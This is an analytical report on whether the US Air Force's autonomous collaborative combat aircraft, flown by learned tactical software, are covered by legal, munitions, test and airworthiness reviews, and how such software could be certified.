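Military lawyers review whether a weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. The Department of Defense requires this review before a service acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, so a weapon needs it even if an operator chooses the targets. The review is binding in effect because the services may support only weapons that are consistent with the law.

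The trigger looks broad because it doesn't require a modification to be substantial, but the directive doesn't define "modification." If an update made the CCA pursue jamming aircraft first, a lawyer might reasonably ask how often the software mistakes a civilian aircraft for a jammer. Lawyers don't test the software themselves, so their opinion on a new version can't be more reliable than the test data they're given.

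A program could get legal approval for a defined range of behavior, such as attacking only aircraft that a person has designated, instead of seeking a new legal opinion every day. This would be sensible for targeting but would not address formation flying.

### Munitions boards and release interlocks

Munitions safety boards assess whether people can store, carry and fire a weapon without an accident. The Air Force has the Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board, and the Navy has the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board. A service normally needs its board's approval before it can use a munition. A new missile would plainly go to the board, but it is less clear whether a CCA carrying an established missile would, since the learned software is in the jet and the missile hasn't changed.

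*Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) examines how Navy safety engineers might review learned software in weapons. Nagy, Sivapragasam and a colleague invented a program in which two robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient. A trained mission planner sets the route, and an image-recognition neural network takes over near the end. They classed delivery to the wrong person as a catastrophic mishap, so weapon safety engineers can treat a wrong target as a safety problem as well as a tactical mistake.

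They thought a learned function probably could not complete the code analysis that MIL-STD-882E requires at index 1, and they preferred to add independent protections that reduce the function's control over the hazard. In their table of stakeholders, a member of the Navy's board knows the software matters to safety but has no set of tasks for checking it, while the sailor or pilot who uses it assumes it is safe. This was in 2021, and the Navy may have developed better methods since.

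Release interlocks are a simpler protection that blocks a weapon from firing or dropping unless certain conditions hold. On a fighter, one condition might be that the landing gear is up. On a CCA, the conditions could include a valid consent signal from the operator and a position inside an approved area.

Engineers examine these interlocks under Section 17 of MIL-HDBK-516C, the Department of Defense's airworthiness handbook, so airworthiness review already covers that part of weapon release. The interlocks become binding once they are in the certification basis, and a change to one would go through the usual airworthiness screening.

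An update to the tactical software doesn't weaken an interlock as long as the two are separate. But an interlock, like a run-time monitor, can't detect that the missile is aimed at the wrong aircraft.

### Safety on the test range

Range safety officials do consider formation flying and maneuver. They ask what could go wrong during a test and who could get hurt, and a team can't fly until the responsible officials approve its plan. They may require empty airspace, a minimum distance between aircraft or a way to end the flight. Search's team took a similar precaution by having a heading ready before the unexpected turn.

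This approach suits learned software because the officials don't have to predict exactly what it will do. If nobody is within ten miles, an unexpected turn is unlikely to hurt anyone. The officials can also approve a plan that covers several software versions, as long as each stays within the same limits. A new version needs another review if it creates a hazard that the plan didn't consider.

The defense research institute CNAS (2025) recommends adapting test safety policies to autonomous systems, partly because an uncrewed aircraft poses a different risk to human life. Adapting the policies could save time on tests in empty airspace, but this difference in risk is a poor reason to relax any of them when a crewed fighter is flying 500 feet away.

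Most of the protection from range safety rules ends with the test. Training ranges also have safety rules for squadrons, but in combat nobody can keep the airspace clear, and the CCA is meant to fly near other aircraft. Officials who approve a range test accept one set of flights under those precautions, so their approval doesn't show that the software is safe without them.

### Operational testing

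Operational testers check whether a system works in realistic conditions with the people who will use it. The Air Force's own test organization runs the trials. DOT&E approves the test plans for major programs and others on its oversight list, and gives Congress an independent assessment. The law generally requires a major program to complete initial operational testing before full-rate production, but a poor assessment doesn't automatically stop the Pentagon from buying or using the system.

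These testers can examine all three functions together. In a good trial, ordinary fighter pilots could lead several CCAs through a simulated attack while the testers check whether the jets keep their distance, maneuver sensibly and propose the right targets.

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains detailed procedures for this kind of testing. Testers must hold back some data from the developers, including situations unlike those in training. They measure whether users can predict the system's actions and react when it does something unexpected. The program manager must set criteria for retesting the system after fielding, and test plans must specify when and how often developers retrain the models.

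However, the manual "does not apply to reinforcement learning," the usual way to train a policy for air combat. Its procedures focus on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, as an image classifier does. The department planned to extend the manual once test procedures for other methods matured. Until it does, software that detects an enemy aircraft in an image may have detailed test procedures, while the policy that controls how the jet flies toward that aircraft does not.

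A CCA still needs operational testing despite the exclusion. Directive 3000.09 requires it for armed aircraft, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the general rules. The Department of Defense (2025) has also issued a guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems, and testers are free to use the manual's methods. They must test the learned policy but have no settled procedure, so two teams could reach different verdicts on the same software.

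#### The cuts at the test office

DOT&E has fewer people to settle such disagreements. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff, citing redundant and nonessential work. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he expected to save $300 million a year. CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who ran the office during the first Trump administration, warned that the cuts would prevent it from meeting its obligations to Congress.

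GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's operational test office had 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The group that handles aircraft went from 14 positions to four, then to six. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, for several reasons.

Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some outside their expertise, and that the losses made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also worried that the services could use the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and early fielding, to avoid some tests. As of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

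DOT&E reported in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it had continued its mission to ensure adequate testing. The services run most of the tests, so GAO's findings are consistent with testing having continued, but they cast doubt on how much outside scrutiny the results get. By June 2026 DOT&E was analyzing its workload in response to questions from Congress, and Senator Warren's office (2026) followed in August with a letter about GAO's review.

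The cuts matter more for learned software than for most weapons because, under Directive 3000.09, DOT&E directs many of the tests that follow an update. If a CCA received new software every working day, spending a day on each version would occupy one official full time. In January, the aircraft group had six authorized positions to cover all its programs. The office could realistically set rules for retesting and audit a sample of versions, but it couldn't review each one.

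### Does the software have to qualify as a pilot does?

Advocates of separation are right that airworthiness engineers never judged a fighter pilot's tactics, but the Air Force reviewed those tactics separately. A pilot qualifies on the aircraft and then for particular missions, flies periodic check flights with an evaluator, and has to practice certain tasks often enough to stay current. A pilot who repeatedly flies too close to the lead aircraft can lose the qualification. If mission autonomy is the pilot in the seat, as Jensen described it, the comparison supports reviewing its judgment separately from airworthiness.

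The published rules don't contain an equivalent qualification for the software. The closest provision is in Directive 3000.09, which requires the services to certify that operators are trained to use autonomous weapons with appropriate care. That certification covers the person supervising the jet. The manual that Search proposed would show that person how hard each task is for an agent, but it wouldn't determine whether the agent may fly.

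A pilot's qualification includes a written standard, a record and an evaluator who can fail the pilot. Defenders could say that crews already criticize each version of the CCA software, much as an instructor does with a student. That feedback is valuable, but it is informal and may lack all three, especially if the people giving it also want the next version quickly.

#### Does one passed test mean as much?

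An evaluator sees a pilot fly only a few maneuvers and has to infer how the pilot would fly the rest. Experience with people makes this reasonable. A pilot who holds position in a gentle turn and a sharp one will almost certainly not steer into the lead aircraft in a medium one. Pilots also want to survive and understand why they must keep their distance.

A learned policy that handles gentle and sharp turns might still fail in a medium turn if that combination of speed and angle was rare in training. Testers therefore need to sample many more situations and look for failures between those the policy handled well.

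Retraining weakens the inference further. A retrained network can get better at an attack and worse at holding formation, whereas a pilot who learns a new attack usually keeps the old skills, so the squadron doesn't repeat the whole qualification. In its manual on operational testing, the Department of Defense warns that training repeatedly on the same inputs can produce different models. A new version may deserve some credit for the previous version's record, but less than a pilot gets for passing a check flight last year.

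Software also has advantages over pilots. Every jet can carry the same weights, so one thorough evaluation can cover the fleet, whereas the Air Force has to evaluate each pilot. However, a flaw in the shared software would be in every jet at once. A frozen policy doesn't get tired or lose skills such as night flying, and testers can replay a near miss ten thousand times with small changes, far more than a pilot could manage.

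A learned policy doesn't lose skill without practice as a pilot does, but it still needs something like a pilot's currency requirements because conditions change after training. The directive comes fairly close to this by requiring that an autonomous weapon have monitoring in place for changes in its environment, data and use before it can pass senior review for fielding. A semi-autonomous CCA would not need that review, although the services must still monitor for changes that call for more testing.

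Frequent attempts create another problem. Suppose that an unsafe policy has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and a supplier submits a different unsafe version every working day for four weeks. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 versions passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. A squadron would notice a pilot who had failed 19 check flights and passed the twentieth. A software program would need to keep the failures on record and use fresh scenarios, or a pass would mean progressively less.

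### What is left uncovered?

The table shows how far each review covers each of the three functions. "None" means that nothing in the review clearly applies to that function. "First fielding" means that the review definitely covers the first version, but someone must decide whether it covers later ones.

| Review | Formation flight | Maneuver | Targeting | What brings a software update back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
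| Directive 3000.09 testing, armed jets only | Through system safety | Through system safety | Yes | Any change, but the depth varies |
| Directive 3000.09 senior review | None | None | First fielding, and only if the jet selects its own targets | A substantial difference from the approved system |
| Legal review | None | None | Yes | A modification, which the directive doesn't define |
| Munitions safety board | None | None | Partly, if the board treats a wrong target as a mishap | A change that affects the munition's safety |
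| Section 17 interlocks | None | None | Controls release, not the choice of target | A change that affects the interlocks |
| Range safety review | During tests | During tests | During live firings | A new hazard in the test plan |
| Operational testing | First fielding | First fielding | First fielding | The program's criteria or DOT&E's direction |
| Pilot-style qualification | None | None | None | Nothing |

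Targeting has by far the most coverage. Only range safety, operational testing and the system safety work under Directive 3000.09 apply to formation flight and maneuver, and range safety mostly stops applying when the jet enters service. Defenders have a reply to each of the main gaps.

| Gap | Defenders' reply | How far the reply goes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the program has to check an updated formation policy in a fielded jet. | Flight autonomy will keep the jets apart. | Far enough if it has an approved separation monitor that works at that distance |
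| An updated policy may maneuver in ways that operational testers never saw. | Simulation can test it overnight, and flight autonomy protects the jet. | Well for the ground and the airframe, less well for other aircraft |
| Software that recommends targets can avoid senior review. | A person still selects the target, and lawyers and testers still look at the weapon. | Mostly, if the person can check the recommendation independently |
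| An unarmed CCA falls outside Directive 3000.09. | It can't shoot anyone, and operational testing still applies. | For targeting but not for collisions |
| The software has no qualification like a pilot's. | The supervising pilot is qualified, and crews assess each version. | Only while the pilot can see a mistake and has time to correct it |

The replies on formation and maneuver depend mainly on flight autonomy, which airworthiness engineers approve. For those functions, the advocates can't rely on other reviews to make up for a weak monitor, because those reviewers mostly assume that someone has already dealt with collisions. A program could narrow the gap without a new review by naming separation from crewed aircraft as a critical safety feature under Directive 3000.09. Testers would then have to check it after every change to an armed jet, including one meant only to improve an attack.

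## Could learned tactical software pass an airworthiness review?

If the critics won, the US Air Force would have to include mission autonomy in each CCA's certification basis. It would be easy to agree on a criterion, such as that a CCA must not fly into its lead aircraft, but much harder to agree on the standard and the method of compliance. Engineers have established methods for showing that hand-written software is safe enough, but several of the most important ones don't work on a trained network. A CCA program would need a new method, a design that relies less on the learned software, or an official willing to accept the risk.

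### Why DO-178C fits a trained network badly

The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Civil regulators accept it, and some military authorities use it too. It mainly governs how a company develops its software because, as DASA points out, examining the code isn't enough to certify the software.

For a hand-written formation function, the work might go like this:

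1. Systems engineers require the CCA to stay at least 300 feet from its lead.
2. Software engineers turn this into a high-level requirement: if the predicted distance falls below 300 feet, command a turn away.
3. They add low-level requirements, such as the formula that predicts the distance.
4. A programmer writes code for each low-level requirement.
5. Testers check the requirements, then measure how much of the code their tests ran.

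The developer records the links between these steps in both directions, so a reviewer can trace any line of code to the requirement it serves, and any requirement to its code and test. A line that serves no requirement may do something nobody intended. The number of these tasks that apply depends on the assurance level. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D is for software whose failure would have only minor effects.

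A trained network breaks the chain at the third step, because no reviewer can point to the weights that keep the jet 300 feet away. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) July 2024 plan for dealing with this problem, explains that designers can still write requirements for the aircraft and the system, but can't derive the network from them or show that it covers them.

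Code coverage also loses its value for a neural network. In hand-written software, it shows which branches the tests have missed, but a network has so few branches that almost any input runs all of its code. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites an experiment in which one random input ran 100% of a network's code. A supplier could therefore report full coverage after testing the formation policy in a single situation.

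Classifying the network's weights as data wouldn't help the software pass review. DO-178C covers data files, such as configuration tables, that change a program's behavior without changing its code, but the developer must verify all the behavior that results from the file. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network.

Failure analysis is difficult for a similar reason. Engineers can list the ways a pump can fail and work out what each would do to the aircraft, but the FAA warns that they may be unable to identify a learned function's abnormal behaviors at all.

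The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned software, because they only require that equipment do its job and that its failures be acceptable. But the agency calls its guidance on how to show this "not adequate." The Air Force could take the same approach by keeping the handbook's criteria and replacing the standards and methods, as Advisory AA-22-02 recommends.

### What has worked at low criticality

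The mismatch matters much less for software that can do little harm. Dmitriev and colleagues reviewed the objectives for level D and concluded that a learned function can meet all of them.

The argument depends on how the work is divided. Systems engineers train the network and give it to the software team as a finished set of low-level requirements. Programmers then write code that performs the network's arithmetic. Testers check the software against ordinary written higher-level requirements, in normal and abnormal conditions. At level D, the developer doesn't have to trace or verify low-level requirements, and so doesn't have to explain the network's weights.

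This reading of DO-178C is sound because the standard requires less assurance for software whose failure would do less harm, but it doesn't make the network any easier to understand.

Dmitriev and colleagues also assume supervised training and weights that stay frozen in flight. A tactical policy can have frozen weights, but engineers usually train it by reinforcement learning. The training method may not matter much at level D, since the tests compare the finished software with written requirements. The hazard is a bigger obstacle, because formation software that could kill the lead pilot would normally be level A unless something else in the design protected against its errors.

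Collins, which supplies the Sidekick software for the CCA, has taken a level D network through part of the civil process. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function, which uses a small neural network instead of a heavier computation to suggest efficient altitudes to airline-style crews. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training and its test results to the FAA, and the two then agreed on a method of compliance. Cofer works for Collins, so the account comes partly from the applicant.

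Formation flying is a large step from there. The heavier computation can supply a right answer for each cruise-level test, but nobody has a list of right answers for a wingman, so testers can only check whether the jet kept its distance and stayed within its other limits. A pilot can also ignore a poor altitude suggestion, whereas a lead pilot may have only a few seconds to get out of a CCA's way.

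The FAA suggests that level D may suit even systems that could cause a small uncrewed aircraft to lose control, because a crash would threaten fewer people. That reasoning doesn't apply to a CCA flying in formation with a crewed fighter.

### How many flight hours would it take?

If engineers can't explain how a policy works, they could try to establish its safety by flying it. Suppose it fails at a constant rate of p per flight hour. The chance that it flies n hours without failing is about e^(−pn). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

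e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

Under the 3/n rule, if the true failure rate were higher than 3/n per hour, there would be less than a 5% chance of flying n hours without a failure. Showing a rate below one failure per 100,000 hours therefore takes about 300,000 hours without a failure. The table applies the rule to an illustrative fleet of 100 jets that each fly 200 hours a year, or 20,000 hours a year in total.

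| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 8 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 18 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 15 years |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 150 years |

If one failure occurs during the test, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the fleet would need 470,000 hours, or nearly 24 years, to support the same claim of one in 100,000. Under the Air Force's risk table, a collision hazard just below that rate would still count as serious.

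The flight hours also have to be representative of the flying that matters. A fleet that spends most of its time cruising to and from the range will build up hours quickly but provide little evidence about hard turns beside another aircraft.

Advocates of separation could fairly object that nobody flies 300,000 hours before approving an autopilot, even though conventional software poses the same statistical problem. Britain's military regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, says in its October 2025 guidance *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* that testing in all foreseeable conditions is infeasible for both AI and complex conventional software, and that testing is no substitute for proper development assurance.

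But an autopilot's approval rests largely on traceable requirements, reviewed code and meaningful coverage, and its flight tests mostly confirm what engineers already have reason to believe. A learned policy has much less of that evidence before flight testing, so its test record has to support more of the safety claim.

Comparing the policy with human pilots doesn't shorten the test either. The Military Aviation Authority says that where AI replaces human decisions, it may be appropriate to require performance at least as good overall as the existing approach. Suppose human wingmen collided once every 200,000 hours, an invented figure. Showing that the policy was no worse would take 600,000 hours without a collision. The comparison is fair, but the fleet in the table would need 30 years to fly that many hours.

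### What can simulation contribute?

A thousand copies of a simulator, each running at ten times normal speed, would simulate 300,000 flight hours in 30 hours. If the policy never failed, engineers could say with 95% confidence that it fails less than once per 100,000 hours in that simulator.

More simulated hours won't reveal a danger that the simulator leaves out, such as a data link that drops several messages just as the lead aircraft turns hard. Engineers would need the same 300,000 hours of real flight to rule out every such omission.

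Simulation is more useful if engineers divide the problem into two parts:

collision rate = rate of dangerous encounters × chance of a collision in each encounter

Suppose the lead aircraft turns sharply into the CCA once every 1,000 flight hours. Collisions from this cause would stay below one per 100,000 hours if the policy failed in fewer than one in 100 such encounters. By the 3/n rule, 300 encounters without a collision would show that with 95% confidence. A simulator could run 300 encounters in minutes, and a test team could fly a sample of them against digital aircraft.

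The encounter rate can be measured in ordinary flying, since the fleet would encounter about 20 of these turns a year. Even a short test program can check simulator inputs such as data delays and engine response, because every flight yields measurements of them.

The saving depends on knowing which encounters are dangerous. If nobody thought of a tanker crossing between the two jets, it won't be among the 300. The FAA lists as an open research question whether a designer can adequately describe the environment in which a learned system will operate.

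Engineers can also measure the policy's sensitivity, meaning how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, this is one of the properties the FAA wants applicants to assess. If engineers could prove that moving the lead by one meter never changes the commanded bank by more than two degrees, each test would also provide evidence about nearby positions. If the same small move could flip the command from left to right, a successful test would provide little evidence about the position next to it.

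Smoothness would also let engineers check fewer points. If they tested three values for each of 20 measurements instead of ten, the number of combinations would fall from 10²⁰ to about 3.5 billion, which a computer could evaluate in about an hour. But this would check only single commands, not whole flights, and the three values might be too far apart to show how the software behaves between them.

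EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, asks for similar evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its guidance calls for measurable limits on how a model performs with data it wasn't trained on. EASA expects developers to combine tests on varied data with mathematical analysis, so even a long list of successful simulations would provide only part of the evidence.

### Does retraining reset the count?

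Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free hours restarts with each new version, because the 3/n rule assumes that every hour comes from the same policy. If the fleet of 100 jets received a new version every working day, it would fly each version for about 80 hours in total. A clean record over 80 hours rules out only failure rates above about one per 27 flight hours.

The FAA takes a similar view of learned software in civil aircraft. A designer may use data from service to train an improved version, but each version has to go through safety assurance, which limits how often the software can be updated. The agency wants methods that scale the assurance effort to the size of the revision. Engineers can trace which functions a change to hand-written code affects, but after retraining they need another way to decide what to retest.

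Engineers could justify giving a new version some credit for its predecessor's record by replaying every encounter from recorded flights and comparing the two versions' commands. If the commands differed in one situation out of 10,000, the engineers could examine those cases closely. This would be good evidence about familiar situations, but not about situations neither version has been tested in.

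A better solution would be to train formation-keeping and attack as separate policies. The supplier could then retrain the attack policy every day but freeze the formation policy for years, letting it accumulate hours. A single network trained to do everything has no part that the supplier could freeze in this way. Even with separate policies, new tactics might put the formation policy in unfamiliar positions, and engineers would have to check for that.

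The software's record on one aircraft can also be weaker evidence of its safety on another. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA's guidance requires a new analysis of the effects of any change to the computer or software that runs a model, and that the earlier approval doesn't automatically carry over. EASA has no authority over the CCA, but the same reasoning applies to any program that swaps mission autonomy between two types of jet. A policy that flew safely on the YFQ-44A might react differently on a YFQ-42A if the second jet's computer delivered its commands a tenth of a second later.

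### Civil methods in 2026

Since 2019, the American body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It covers the choice of training data, the training, checks on the trained model, and the model's installation on the aircraft. The developer must also confirm that the installed model performs as the trained one did, because the aircraft's computer may do the arithmetic differently.

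The first issue of ARP6983 / ED-324 won't cover the usual kind of tactical policy. According to an August 2025 committee presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), it covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning, up to level C. A developer can't use it if the hazard analysis requires level A or B. A second issue will add more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

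The committee received about 1,800 comments in SAE's first ballot and then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate study of what reinforcement learning would require has a target date of June 2027.

Even level C could help the CCA, because it is the minimum Fenn and colleagues would accept for a learned function behind a level A monitor. The new standard would give developers a way to try to meet level C, though at first only for supervised learning. A program could also be assigned level C because it underrated the hazard, as Boeing did with MCAS, and no development standard would correct that mistake.

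According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft standard puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. The FAA's approach has an advantage for a learned policy that changes often, because testers can measure a new model's errors overnight but can't audit a supplier's whole training process that quickly. A good development process is still valuable where testing is limited.

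#### EASA and reinforcement learning

EASA began more cautiously than the FAA, writing general guidance before approving individual products. Its March 2024 guidance covered mainly supervised learning and software that assists people or works with them. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would not initially accept learned components at levels A or B. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency's formal rule proposal in November 2025 also left out reinforcement learning, though it planned to add it later.

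In June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue of its guidance, covering reinforcement learning and "advanced automation," including operations where the person is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Such operations are closer to those of a CCA than anything in the earlier guidance. The proposal was a consultation draft, with comments due by 12 August, so it didn't yet give developers a settled route to approval.

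#### The FAA's timetable

The FAA wants companies to start with low-criticality functions and build experience. In 2024 it estimated that regulators might agree on methods for high-criticality learned systems in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. It expected software that keeps learning in service to take longer.

The FAA says that ACAS X, a newer family of collision-avoidance systems, replaced hand-written scenarios with weighted risk models developed through machine learning. ACAS X is a useful precedent for a separation monitor. It is less useful for a tactical policy, which may need to fly close to other aircraft, because ACAS X is designed only to avoid collisions.

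Researchers have also started on level A. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues use a learned system that lines an aircraft up with a runway as their test case. They organize the safety argument around three "overarching properties," which the FAA and NASA have explored as an alternative to the usual objectives. For a formation policy, the properties would raise these questions:

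- **Intent:** Is 300 feet the right minimum distance?
- **Correctness:** Does the policy keep that distance in all foreseeable conditions?
- **Innocuity:** Could anything else it has learned, such as cutting across the lead's nose, cause harm?

The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. It is also the property that most worries critics of the CCA, because a policy can learn dangerous behavior that no requirement mentions. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which is a research report and not an approval, covers work done from 2021 to 2024 and still recommended new standards and certification processes for AI.

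### What do military authorities examine?

Military authorities, not civil regulators, have to decide whether a learned dogfighting policy belongs in airworthiness review. Britain, Australia and the US naval airworthiness community all look mainly at what the software could do to the aircraft and to people.

#### Britain

Britain has broadened the range of learned components it scrutinizes. The Military Aviation Authority's 2024 notice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (RN 2024/01), covered safety-critical systems with "direct influence" on an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The October 2025 guidance (RN 2025/04) covers safety-related systems with "an influence" on them.

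Under the 2024 wording, a supplier could argue that mission autonomy influences the flight path only indirectly when it chooses a formation point, because flight autonomy moves the controls. That argument is very hard to make under the 2025 wording. The Military Aviation Authority excludes logistics and administrative software, but not tactical software.

It recommends that early projects use models that stay fixed once installed, operate within defined conditions and have monitors "developed using traditional techniques." It also warns that systems adjusting their own behavior in flight would bring significant certification challenges if they performed safety-related functions. A CCA policy with frozen weights would avoid that problem even if the supplier retrained it daily, though each new version would still need evidence.

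For uncrewed aircraft outside full certification, the Military Aviation Authority scales its scrutiny to the risk to other people's lives, the aircraft's technical characteristics and how it will operate. An aircraft flying alone over the sea could therefore get a lighter review than one running the same software beside a crewed fighter. If learned software can't meet a standard, applicants may rely on trials, analysis and continued monitoring in service. They must also acknowledge that the software might behave abnormally, and they must reduce the resulting risk.

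Some of the guidance Britain suggests doesn't yet suit reinforcement learning. Britain lists the unfinished SAE and EUROCAE standard and AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety case for machine learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) finds that AMLAS doesn't directly fit reinforcement learning and proposes an adapted version. The paper's example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without a collision. That is a sensible first case, but a jet, unlike a wheeled vehicle, can't stop when it meets something unexpected.

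#### The US naval summits

In June 2021, airworthiness specialists from the US armed services, NASA, the FAA, universities and aircraft companies met to work out how to certify an autonomous function that operates without human supervision. Costello and Adams (2023) report in *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* that the group chose aerial refueling as its test case, in which an uncrewed jet had to fly its fuel probe into a drogue, the basket at the end of a tanker's hose.

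Conventional software would use satellite positioning to bring the jet within 5 to 20 feet of the drogue. A neural network would then find the drogue in a camera image, and conventional software would steer the probe toward it. A separate conventional monitor would keep the jet out of a zone around the tanker. The learned function could act only inside a "corridor of autonomy," a defined space behind the tanker with some room for normal movement.

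The specialists agreed that this design could lead to a permanent flight clearance. Earlier uncrewed refueling tests had flown under interim clearances, which required extra precautions and weren't meant for general fleet use. Costello and Adams think learned functions need an independent monitor, and they would base the depth of the safety work on how critical each function is.

Refueling is formation flying at very close range, so the summit supports the critics' claim that such functions belong in airworthiness review. It also supports the advocates' claim that good conventional software can constrain a learned function. But the learned part only estimated the drogue's position, while a formation policy would decide where the whole aircraft should go.

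The tanker is also easier to follow than a maneuvering fighter. If a fighter turned at 10 degrees per second, the turn would sweep a corridor fixed 500 feet off its wing through the air at about 87 feet per second. The CCA would have to follow that movement or leave the corridor, perhaps when the fight required it to do something else.

A second summit, in June 2022, focused on evidence. *The National Airworthiness Council artificial intelligence working group (NACAIWG) summit proceedings 2022* (Parry, Costello and colleagues, 2023) describes its goal as agreeing on a test plan to support a naval risk assessment of a learning-enabled system. Neither summit set binding rules, but both treated learned software as something for airworthiness authorities to assess.

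#### Australia

Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) treats software as a "part and appliance," so it counts as part of the aircraft, like a physical component. DASA bases its safety and assurance work on how the software could contribute to hazards, and it approves major design changes that involve software. Its overview of aviation software contains no special rules for learned models.

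DASA looks for software requirements in both Section 15 of the American handbook and Section 14, which covers system safety. The US Air Force leaves Section 14 out of its screening test. DASA also expects the certification basis to address an uncrewed aircraft's military role and its ability to avoid other aircraft, so an Australian reviewer would have several reasons to look at formation software.

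The table compares these approaches with those of the civil regulators.

| Authority | What determines the scrutiny | Purpose or hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | How severe a failure would be | Hazard |
| EASA | The safety risk and how much people rely on the AI | Hazard |
| Military Aviation Authority | Influence on flight path, propulsion or safety features, then risk | Mostly hazard |
| US naval summits | How critical the function is | Hazard |
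| DASA | Contribution to aircraft hazards | Hazard |

### Approval without full compliance

Learned tactical software could win military approval before it could meet civil rules. Costello and Adams explain that the Department of Defense can accept the risk of software whose safety work is unfinished, and that civil certification has no equivalent. Bringing mission autonomy into airworthiness review therefore wouldn't automatically ground the CCA.

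The official would still need an estimate of the risk. For a version with 80 hours without a failure and no other evidence, that estimate would range from almost zero to one failure every 27 hours. Encounter tests and an approved monitor could narrow the range considerably. The Military Aviation Authority tells applicants to include the uncertainty in their safety case, which would keep a program from presenting a guess as a measured rate.

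Operating limits could then preserve most of the update speed that the Air Force wants. A flight release might let a new version fly in empty airspace the next morning but keep it at least a mile from crewed aircraft until it had passed its 300 encounters.
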